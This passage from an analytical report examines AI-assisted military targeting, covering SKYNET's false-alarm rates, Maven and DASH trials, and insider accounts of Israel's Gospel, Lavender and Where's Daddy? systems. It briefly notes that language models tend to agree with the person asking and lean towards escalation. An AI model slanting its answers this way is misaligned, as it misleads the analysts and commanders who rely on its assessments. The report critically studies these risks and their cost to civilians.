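SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), used mobile-phone records from Pakistan to look for people whose behaviour resembled that of al-Qaeda couriers. *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, a leaked slide deck that The Intercept published in 2015, reports a false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent when the program missed half of the known couriers.

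The agency had records on about 55 million people, so a false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent would mean about 99,000 false alarms, as Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) points out. Other tests in the slides produced a rate of 0.008 percent, which would still mean about 4,400. The actual number of couriers is unclear from the slides, so the table shows results for three assumed numbers, on the assumption that the program finds half of the couriers.

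| Assumed couriers among 55 million people | Precision at 0.18% false alarms | Precision at 0.008% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

With 1,000 couriers and the higher false-alarm rate, only one flagged person in 200 would be a courier. The launcher detector in the earlier example wrongly flags 0.67 percent of ordinary vehicles at its strict threshold, more than three times SKYNET's rate. Its precision is still 90 percent because one vehicle in ten is a launcher.

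The test also included only seven known couriers. The NSA trained the program on six of them and a sample of ordinary users, then checked whether it could find the seventh, repeating this for each courier. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* adds that the program used 80 variables per person. With seven cases, one more hit or miss changes the measured miss rate by 14 percentage points, and a result near 50 percent is statistically compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 10 to 90 percent. All seven worked for al-Qaeda's senior leadership, so the test did not measure how well the program would find other kinds of courier.

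The testers measured the false-alarm rate on 100,000 randomly chosen phone users, whom they assumed to be innocent. This sample was much larger, though some of the users could have been couriers. Patrick Ball, a data scientist who has testified before war crimes tribunals, told Ars Technica that a flaw in the training made the results scientifically unsound. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, he granted that the learning method was generally good.

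The 99,000 people in this calculation are possible false alarms, and the slides do not show that anyone attacked them. If the population included 1,000 couriers, couriers would be about 275 times as common on the program's list as in the whole population. The list might therefore be useful for deciding whose records to study next, but it would be indefensible to use it as a list of people to strike.

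The system apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas to report. In a false-alarm rate, he is one error among thousands, whether being flagged leads to a closer look at his phone records or to a missile strike.

### Counts of targets and decisions

The most quoted figure for Maven's output compares staff sizes. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, matched the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The study, written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on interviews and a visit to the corps. The corps achieved this in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, which progress from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The comparison gives no error rate for either cell, and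 a practice range does not test whether files record a building's conversion to civilian use.

Probasco also reports that General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged the project's progress by the efficiency of targeting instead of by software milestones, which left the developers free to change course. This was sensible project management because it tied the software to something soldiers needed. It is also unusually direct evidence that the organisation itself aimed to work faster and with fewer staff.

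Army leaders then hoped that firing units could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour. This goal included decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them, so it does not amount to 1,000 strikes. If a cell of 20 people made all the decisions, with one person on each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. That is also the fastest pace in the worked model, at which reviewers caught only 11 percent of errors.

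Another set of figures describes a rise from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision and then to 5,000 with language models. The figures come from Manson's interviews with officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image recognition, but accounts word them differently. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising an extract from Manson's book, writes that US forces were "hitting" these numbers. GZERO Media (2026) writes that the system could "process" 1,000 and then 5,000. CSIS cites an anonymous NGA official as saying that targeting speed increased fivefold, on top of an earlier tenfold increase.

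The strike record from Iran makes "process" the more plausible word. US Central Command announced more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours. By 11 March, the twelfth day, the count was 5,500, according to a briefing that CSET cites. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House put the total at more than 13,000 after 38 days. The average fell to about 410 a day after the first day and to about 290 after 11 March. At 5,000 a day, US forces would have passed the final total in under three days. The 5,000 figure is best read as a claim about capacity, and it does not show how many targets the system nominated or how many an officer approved.

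The strikes on the first day cannot all be attributed to AI. CSIS calls 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Manson cautions that the number may not be due to AI. How many targets a force can hit when a war begins also depends on its supply of missiles and aircraft, and on the months its staff have had to prepare deliberate targets.

The contractor's figures are even less precise. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By those figures, planning each target took at least 1,300 times as much labour in 2003. He also said the technology was making US service members 50 times more productive than the adversary. Because Palantir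 sells the software, its estimates need independent checking before anyone relies on them.

Some of the speed comes from removing people from steps. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers had identified six points in a decision cycle where people took part. In her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. Removing someone who only copied coordinates between screens may do no harm, and may even prevent typing errors, but it is riskier if that person would have noticed that two sources disagreed.

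### Trials of AI-generated plans

The US Air Force has published more about software that drafts plans than about software that nominates targets. Its DASH trials compare military staff with tools that companies build in about two weeks. In the first, held in 2025, the Air Force found that AI made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than humans made.

The second trial, in July 2025, involved choosing aircraft and weapons for a given set of targets. Major General Robert Claude said that the tools drafted ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while human staff drafted three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the tools were 400 times faster per plan. Claude added that some of the machine plans were unworkable and that their faults were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show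 Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that chose an infrared weapon for cloudy weather.

The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), rates the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. It also reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be faulty, and checking all 6,000 at one minute each would take a person 100 hours. A planner needs one good plan and perhaps a few alternatives, so most of the 6,000 add little unless other software can reliably discard the bad ones.

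In the third trial, in September 2025, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", against 48 percent of the human teams' plans. The humans took about 19 minutes and the software less than one, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. This is strong evidence that software can outperform people under the conditions of the test. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that organisers gave participants problems outside their usual training and about 20 pages of new documents, and deliberately put them under time pressure. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance for its software beforehand.

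The headline also compares the best of several tools with the humans' overall result. If seven tools each produced valid plans 85 percent of the time, and the Air Force scored 40 plans from each, the highest score would probably be about 92 percent by chance. Luck of this size cannot explain the gap between 97 and 48 percent, but it is a reason to retest the top-scoring tool before expecting 97 percent again.

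The software had handled weather badly in the second trial, and the third trial only partly included it. The simulator could not represent weather properly, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures manually. A high score in the third trial therefore did not show that developers had fixed the earlier fault. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and drafting options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

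*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the series has continued in 2026. In *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026), Ohlund again described the results as thousands of solutions. For targeting, the share of plans that pass expert review would be more informative than the number drafted. A valid plan in these trials also assumes a valid target, because the organisers supplied the problems. The same software could draft a technically excellent plan for striking the wrong building.

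### What speed and volume are worth

Defenders of these systems reasonably reply that a mobile launcher may leave within minutes, so an accurate nomination that arrives an hour later is useless. Manson gives an example from Ukraine, where US staff passed on the location of what they believed was a launcher and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later. In Iran, according to Klare, US officials saw Maven's speed as a way to disable Iranian forces faster than they could recover. "Shortening kill chains is universally good," said Brigadier General John Cogbill of US Central Command, as quoted by Hvylya.

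Strikes planned with slower methods also kill the wrong people. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, both of which happened despite large staffs and elaborate procedures. Probasco describes targeting without Maven as "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors". According to Breaking Defense (2026), supporters go further and argue that algorithms will make decisions precise enough to reduce civilian and friendly-fire deaths.

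These arguments justify wanting speed, but not measuring success by a daily count. Cogbill's "universally" is too strong, because a shorter sequence helps only if the target is right. A force that needs 20 people where it once needed 2,000 could assign another 20 to look for evidence against each nomination and still use far fewer people than before.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose next using software to resupply artillery with ammunition and to plan air missions, which currently takes 72 hours. They note that faster targeting makes artillery units run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too. A high target count can therefore exhaust a force's ammunition, and the count does not show whether the first thousand targets deserved that ammunition more than the next.

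In Ukraine, drone units submit video of their strikes and receive points for the hits that officials verify. They can exchange these points for drones and other equipment. The number of points depends on the target, and officials have changed the values as military priorities changed.

Unlike a nomination quota, the scheme does not reward a unit for putting a dubious target on a list. Officials can also correct a poor weighting by changing the point values. But video is better evidence that a vehicle burned than of how its loss affected the enemy, and a crew that holds fire because civilians are nearby has no hit to submit. The lack of credit for restraint may matter little on an evacuated stretch of front but a great deal in a town. It remains unclear whether the points have drawn units away from valuable targets that are hard to film.

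Counts of strikes also leave out their effect on the war. The White House total for Iran included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. These categories are more informative than a bare total, but they do not show how many targets still functioned afterwards or how quickly Iran replaced them. The former defence secretary Jim Mattis has warned that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy. Manson noted in April 2026 that the United States had struck some 12,000 targets in Iran but had not yet achieved its stated aims there.

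The White House described every target as a legitimate military one, while The New York Times and other outlets reported visible destruction of civilian facilities. The total number of strikes cannot settle that disagreement, because it includes strikes on wrongly identified buildings as well as strikes on missile stores.

### Language models and intelligence work

Language models are harder to evaluate because much of their output is prose. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in large collections of text. They then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks whose answers a program can check. This training makes the model broadly useful, but none of these objectives measures whether an intelligence file is accurate and current.

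Further training can adapt a model to military work. Mark Munsell, then NGA's director of data and digital innovation, told SpaceNews that the agency would fine-tune commercial models on its own data and reporting. The models would then learn the agency's vocabulary and formats. But if testers score a model by how closely it reproduces past assessments, it will receive full marks for repeating an old mistake, as a vehicle detector does for copying its annotators' mistakes.

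The reported uses come close to the decision to strike. Livingstone writes that Claude, within Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. According to Klare, users could ask for lists of a given type of target, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and the system could review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Manson says in the conversation with Bateman that language models speed up the steps around finding targets in imagery but do not find the targets themselves.

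The main public figure for their contribution is the fivefold gain in targeting speed. Maven's summaries, rankings and legal drafts have no comparable public error rate. The nearest thing to one comes from the third DASH trial, where Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant outputs). Henley describes the monitoring as diligent, but Ohlund did not say how many outputs they checked. By the auditors' rule of thumb, finding no hallucinations in 30 randomly chosen outputs would show only that the rate was below 10 percent.

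The trial was also easier for software than intelligence work is. The tools received a fixed set of documents that people had verified, whereas intelligence reports contradict each other and some contain deliberate lies. It is unclear how many of the tools relied on language models, which Ohlund himself warned may not have learned military jargon and acronyms.

Hallucination is only one kind of error. Suppose a file contains 50 reports on a building. Forty-nine describe it as a barracks, most of them copied from the first, and a recent one describes children arriving each morning. A summary based on the 49 would cover 98 percent of the reports and have a source for every sentence, but it would omit the one report that should have stopped a strike. A useful test would plant such a report in realistic files and measure how often the summary includes it. Testers could also vary the report's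 date and its position in the file.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Manson notes that language models tend to agree with the person asking and that several studies have found they lean towards escalation. An analyst who asks for evidence that a building is a command post may therefore receive a more confident case than one who asks what the building is used for. Testers could put both questions to the same model with the same file and compare the answers. Some developers have the model check its own work before it replies, which can catch a misquoted coordinate but not an outdated file.

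More recent information may exist where the software cannot reach it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that for air missions and ammunition supply the main obstacle was access to data, much of which individual units kept in slides and spreadsheets. If the same is true of target files, a model could correctly summarise all the data it has and still leave out what a neighbouring unit already knew.

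A model can draft a coherent legal argument from a file that is wrong. A headquarters that tracked only how quickly staff completed legal reviews would record an improvement even if the drafts relied on such files. To measure quality, it would need lawyers to check a sample of the drafts against independent evidence, because reading the drafts alone would mostly reveal clumsy writing. The lawyers would also need to weigh a civilian site wrongly cleared for attack far more heavily than a clumsy paragraph.

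## Insider testimony about target production in Gaza

Most of what outsiders know about the thresholds and review times that Israel used in Gaza comes from Israeli intelligence personnel who spoke to journalists, nearly always anonymously. +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published two joint investigations. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services, and *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers who served in the war. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people for an investigation that the NZ Herald republished in December 2024. The Israeli military rejects the central claims.

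### A target bank that ran dry

A target bank is a list of sites and people, with their locations, that a military prepares so that it can strike as soon as a war begins. According to the Post's sources, Israeli analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources and keep it current, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Building the bank took years, but intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks of war in 2014 and after ten days in 2021.

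In 2019 the military created a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to produce targets faster with AI. Its best-known tool is the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which combines the outputs of hundreds of algorithms. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. A former officer told the Post that such tools reduced a week of work to 30 minutes. Analysts vet the Gospel's recommendations, and if they pass, a senior officer adds them to the target bank.

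Aviv Kochavi, who had just retired as chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said the new "machine" produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. The two rates differ by a factor of 730, but the lower one cannot describe normal output. Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken a century to prepare at 50 a year. An officer later said that data science had helped to hit 450 targets in the 2021 war, or about 30 percent of the total.

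The number of targets that Israel actually struck rose much less, by the figures that +972 Magazine collected.

| Campaign in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | about 190 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The daily average in 2023 was two to four times that of the earlier campaigns. Israel also sustained that rate for longer, which required adding new targets to its target bank.

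A target bank can run out because analysts work slowly or because few valuable targets remain. Faster software solves the first problem, as with the buried rockets. In the second case, it can add only less important targets. Senior Hamas commanders went into tunnels when the war began. Sources said that the Gospel instead made it possible to attack the homes of relatively junior members, whom one officer called "garbage targets".

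A count of new targets does not distinguish a rocket launcher from a junior member's home. A source who had worked in the new division said staff followed a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth and felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". If that is accurate, the failure was in the organisation's quota and would have occurred even with perfect software.

The Gospel may also have had a fault in its model. A review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank that generally supports Israel's use of the technology, found that the system had data on what analysts had accepted as targets but not on what they had examined and rejected. Without rejected examples, software has little basis for learning what makes a building harmless. An officer of the institute said he hoped the military had since corrected this.

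Commanders also had trouble telling which recommendations needed extra care. Former senior officers told the Post that intelligence reports did not distinguish between findings from algorithms and those from human sources. An internal audit had found that some Arabic-language software missed slang. For instance, Hamas members used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not tell when they were talking about bombs rather than fruit. Another audit found that the software's predictions were less accurate than a human officer's.

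Some of the destruction may have been intended, rather than a failure to meet the objective. The military said 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it hit in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that striking such buildings was meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The military said each of these attacks had a legitimate military target. If the sources are right, harm to civilian life was part of the aim, and a better proxy for that aim would not have protected civilians.

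### How Lavender scored people

Before the war, officers used the term "human target" for a senior commander whom the military could kill at home even with civilians nearby. To confirm a target, staff had to cross-check the evidence of his role, find his address and learn when he was there. They could do this for a few dozen people. After Hamas led the attack of 7 October 2023, in which about 1,200 people died, the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank, according to +972 Magazine. That made tens of thousands of people eligible, many of whom Israel had not routinely tracked. The wider definition created the demand for software that could find people who fit it.

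Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers supplied data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and the software learned which characteristics those members shared, then looked for them in everyone else. It gave nearly every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The Post's sources said a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or were named in Hamas files.

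Two of these signs became far more common once the bombing began. By late November 2023, 1.7 million people had fled their homes, and an officer said that Palestinians changed phones all the time during the war. Unless the developers adjusted for this, fleeing could have moved civilians up the list, which would be an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. It is unclear whether the developers made that adjustment.

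A source who had worked with the data science team objected to the training examples. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who are rescuers. The error is in the labels, so a model that works as trained should give a high score to a rescue worker who phones the same people at the same hours as the rescue workers in the training data. Raising the threshold would not reliably remove him, and a test against the same labels would count his high score as correct.

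In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) tries to reconcile the press reports with the military's account and treats Lavender as a system that learns from labelled examples. A legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point treats it the same way. Both rely on the published reports, so they clarify how such a system would work but do not confirm that Lavender worked that way.

### The 90 percent check and the movable threshold

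According to the sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Sources said the military asked them to treat a name on the list essentially as an order.

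The sources called this figure accuracy, but the check measured precision. This kind of test was sensible, but it used the wrong criterion if it counted Hamas's civilian employees as affiliated, because the policy covered only the military wing. The staff may also have relied on some of the records that had produced the scores.

Four sources said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people, but the military denies that such a list exists. An error rate of 10 percent would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 7 and 14 percent, or 2,600 to 5,100 people. But the list did not have a fixed length, which is probably a bigger problem than sampling error.

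B., a senior officer, said that the list peaked at 37,000 people and that the number depended on "where you set the bar". On days when too few people scored above the usual threshold, officers used a lower one to choose whom to attack. He described constant pressure from above: "Bring us more targets." He said that when officers widened the definition, the machine began to mark civil defence workers and police officers. A sample drawn at the stricter setting would therefore understate the errors on the longer list.

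The published totals also suggest that the longest list was less than 90 percent correct. At 90 percent, 33,300 of the 37,000 people listed would be real members. +972 Magazine reports an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza, so the other 3,300 would have to come from Islamic Jihad, and Lavender would have to have missed almost nobody. If the two groups instead had 36,000 members in total and Lavender found 80 percent of them, 28,800 people on the list would be members and 8,200, or 22 percent, would not. The estimates of Hamas's strength are rough, so this calculation gives a reason to doubt the 10 percent error rate but doesn't establish a different one.

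None of these numbers is a count of deaths. Some people on the list were never attacked, and strikes on others missed. Officers could also have removed some wrong names at review.

### What reviewers checked in 20 seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and checked only that the person was male, which he could tell from a voice. The military wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. He said the most common error occurred when a Hamas member gave his phone to someone else. The check would catch this error if the phone went to his wife, but not if it went to his son or brother, even if the reviewer listened for an hour.

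The 20 seconds spent on each target have become the best-known detail of the testimony, but a lack of time does not fully explain them. B. handled dozens of targets a day, and 50 targets at 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes. He surely had other duties, and each strike still needed an estimate of civilian harm, but an officer with a ten-hour shift could have spent several minutes on each name if his commanders had wanted him to. The checks were short mainly because his commanders had accepted a 10 percent error rate for the list as a whole and saw little reason to check individuals.

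Automation bias explains only part of the account, because the rules did not require officers to open the raw intelligence and they often saw no contrary evidence. B.'s description does resemble complacency, however. He said staff at first checked the machine's output for mistakes but stopped after it kept getting things right.

The Post reported that a review could take from three minutes to five hours. It also reported that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. In some cases, according to the Post, poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration, and another source said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. These accounts support +972 Magazine's most serious claim, but they also indicate that practice differed between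 units and perhaps from week to week.

Some of the officers defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that it made sense to spend an analyst's time on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, even at the risk of attacking the wrong person. Grief and anger could well have made human judgment worse that month, but testing B.'s argument would require the error rate of officers who worked without Lavender under the same conditions, which neither investigation provides. The second argument includes only the wasted strike on an unimportant target and leaves out the harm to the family in the house, which is the same whatever rank the software assigned.

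### Where's Daddy? and the moment to strike

Once Lavender had marked a person, officers had to find him. They copied names from its lists into tracking programs, including Where's Daddy?, that followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

The best time to strike is when the target is in a known place, preferably doing something of military importance, with few civilians nearby. Presence at home meets only the first condition, and it makes the third less likely because a man who comes home at night usually joins his wife and children. Sources said that no military activity took place in most of the homes, and that the military chose them because surveillance could easily link each person to a house. Even with a correct label and a strict threshold, using presence at home as the trigger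 would select the time when a strike would kill the most relatives.

An officer identified as A. gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If every house were like that, 100 strikes at 90 percent precision would kill 90 members, 10 wrongly marked men and 1,000 others. With a perfect list, the 100 strikes would still kill 1,000 civilians, only 10 fewer. Cancelling the ten mistaken strikes instead would save 110 people. A.'s numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that the decision to attack people at home could matter much more for civilian deaths than Lavender's errors.

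The alert could also be out of date by the time the bomb fell. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved to another house with his family by the time the air force struck at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building that was hit. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a home when the intended target was not inside.

The quota affected this stage too. One officer said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He thought it made sense at the time, and later considered it a serious decision for someone at his level to make.

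### Limits on civilian deaths

Two sources said that in the first weeks the military allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and sometimes approved more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. They said the military had previously allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a *high-level* militant. General Peter Gersten said that in the US-led campaign against the Islamic State group, the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

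A fixed limit on civilian deaths is a proxy for proportionality. It saves time because staff only compare two numbers, but it ignores what the attack would achieve. A cook and the leader of a rocket crew might both count as junior, though killing the crew leader would bring a much larger military advantage. B. said the limit dropped to five after the first week, making attacks difficult because families were at home, and then rose again. He did not explain why it rose. If commanders raised it to restore the number of strikes, the limit had become another threshold they could move to meet demand.

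The limit was also only as reliable as the estimate of how many people were inside. According to officers in the Lavender investigation, which Green Social Thought reprinted in full, software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. If half were thought to have left, a house of ten people was counted as five.

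This can be badly wrong for a single house even when it is right for the neighbourhood. Suppose two houses each held ten people, and one family has fled. The software counts five people in each house, which gives the correct total of ten. Both houses fall within a limit of five, but a strike on the house that is still occupied would kill ten people, or twenty if the family that fled is sheltering there. A source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

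A soldier told the Post about a variant used for some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Staff estimated how many people remained in a district from the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast, then divided that estimate by the usual population. A result of 25 percent or less appeared in green, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The formula missed small children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. Such a method is useful for tracking crowd movement, but it cannot establish that a particular building is empty. Human Rights Watch (2024) also assessed phone tracking of evacuated areas as one of four digital tools.

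After earlier strikes on people, intelligence staff carried out battle damage assessment, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls, to learn whether the target had died and who had died with him. Sources said the military dropped this step for junior targets to save time. Without it, staff could not learn whether the 90 percent figure was still right, whether the occupancy estimates were too low or whether the targets had been at home, and the count of strikes would keep rising regardless of the answers.

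### The Israeli military's replies

The Israel Defense Forces published their fullest reply in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. They deny that the two systems select targets autonomously and that the military uses them to strike in breach of international law (IDF, 2024). They say the Gospel suggests objects that may have a military connection. An analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. They describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups, and say that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target.

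The statement adds that identifying a target does not authorise a strike. It says an operational commander decides after considering legal and humanitarian advice, and must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually. The military's procedures do not permit commanders to approve strikes by category. The statement also maintains that the tools reduce mistakes by showing analysts more sources, and more current ones.

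In an April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF said that it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. It also pointed out that proportionality depends on what commanders knew before a strike, not on the result. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military had earlier credited the Gospel with reducing civilian casualties.

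The military's argument about better information is plausible, since a database showing an analyst that a phone changed hands last week could save the new owner's life. Its point about the setting is also strong. Even officers who criticized the military agreed that Hamas places military assets near civilian buildings and runs tunnels under hospitals and schools. Some civilian deaths would have resulted from this under any system of target production.

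Most of the military's reply, however, describes what the rules require, so both it and the officers' accounts of what they did can be accurate. A rule that an analyst must examine each target independently does not establish how long the examination took or what it covered. The military could settle much of this by publishing review times or the results of its sample check, but the reply contains no figures on either.

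The military's statements are hard to reconcile with what its own officers have said on two points. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of a data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that looks for dangerous people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that people make the final decisions. That sounds like a prediction of whether a person is a militant, though he may have been describing a system other than Lavender or one no longer in use. In November 2023 the military's spokesperson said that the Gospel used automatic tools to "produce targets at a fast pace", but the military later denied that the tools generate targets on their own. The words "on their own" may make the two statements consistent, but only if the analyst's contribution was substantial, which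 is disputed.

### Doubts from outside and later disclosures

Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, at first doubted that the software had such a large role. In RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, he reasoned that commanders would want several people to cross-check each target, which would take back some of the time that AI saved. He thought it more likely that machines found patterns and humans created the targets. RUSI's *Gaza civilian deaths test Israel's AI precision claims* (2024) quotes him as saying that the odds of even Israel using such an autonomous system were low.

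RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published in July 2024, revises its author's earlier assessment in light of the Lavender reports. It calls Israel's use of AI a case of "misplaced purpose". It argues that the same software, used with a high threshold and evidence from other sources, could have helped analysts build a fuller picture of each target, but that Israel used it to expand and speed up targeting instead. The paper blames human choices and warns that without assessments after strikes, a model repeats its errors and may get worse. It also stresses that the facts in the press reports remain contentious and that outsiders cannot verify them without access to the systems.

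Sylvia thinks the number of strikes makes thorough review of each target unlikely, but the number alone is weaker evidence than it seems. The Post reports that the target centre had about 300 soldiers. If each worked eight hours a day, that comes to about five and a half hours of staff time for each of the 429 targets struck on an average day. Many of the soldiers must have done other work, and they also handled targets that were never struck. But a force with that many staff could have reviewed its targets with some care, so the case for hasty review depends mainly on what the officers said about the rules they followed.

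*The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) repeats the argument and notes that the systems are still closed to outsiders. It also describes a March 2025 report by +972 Magazine that Unit 8200 was developing a language model, trained on intercepted Arabic conversations, that analysts could query about particular people. Such training might help with the slang that the older software could not handle, but it would not remove the risk of a fluent, misleading summary.

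In 2026 Haaretz reported on internal military documents about Server in the Sky, software on board Israeli drones that flew extensively over Gaza. The software detects and classifies targets and determines which information to pass on. The documents show what software the military installed more reliably than recollection does, but the reported details do not include error rates or explain how operators reviewed the software's output.

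### What anonymous testimony can and cannot establish

The officers described their own conduct, some of it damaging to themselves. One said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. People seldom invent admissions like that, and B. admitted the system's errors while defending its use. Their testimony is good evidence that officers in some target rooms worked from Lavender's lists with very little checking. The Post's sources also described the scores, the weaker corroboration and the check for male targets, but readers cannot tell whether any of those sources are among these officers. The Guardian's reports use the same six testimonies, so they add no further witnesses.

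The officers also had reasons to tell the story in a particular way. Someone who approved a strike on a family may prefer to remember himself as a rubber stamp, and those who agreed to talk may have been more troubled than their colleagues. They also disagree on some important details. An officer identified as E. said that mass strikes on junior members lasted only a week or two. Other sources said that the military approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and that tens of thousands of names were in the tracking systems "several weeks" into it. If E. is right, the approved lists may have been used in the mass bombing only briefly.

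The testimony of six people is not enough to establish how common the 20-second review was across the military, how many people on the list died, or how many civilians died because of a wrong score rather than because a correctly identified man was at home. It is also not enough to separate the effect of the software from that of the decision to target every member regardless of rank. Some internal critics told the Post that AI accelerated the killing by making a larger target list practical. That is likely, but a force determined to strike at that rate could also have used poorer lists drawn up by hand.

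The military could answer more of these questions by releasing its records of the threshold in force each day, the results of the sample check, the time each reviewer spent on a file and the names of those struck. For junior targets, even a full release might not show who died, because the officers say nobody was checking.

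## Incident investigations of the Minab school strike and the Patriot shootdowns

The US strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab has drawn far more scrutiny than the Gaza strikes on junior targets, after which, by the officers' account, nobody checked who had died. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during lessons. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that two missiles hit the school, but AP (2026) could not verify the number.

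Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths in war, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to the AP investigation quoted in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Earlier, hospital doctors had estimated at least 108 bodies on the first day, and Iranian state media had later reported 182 deaths. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school.

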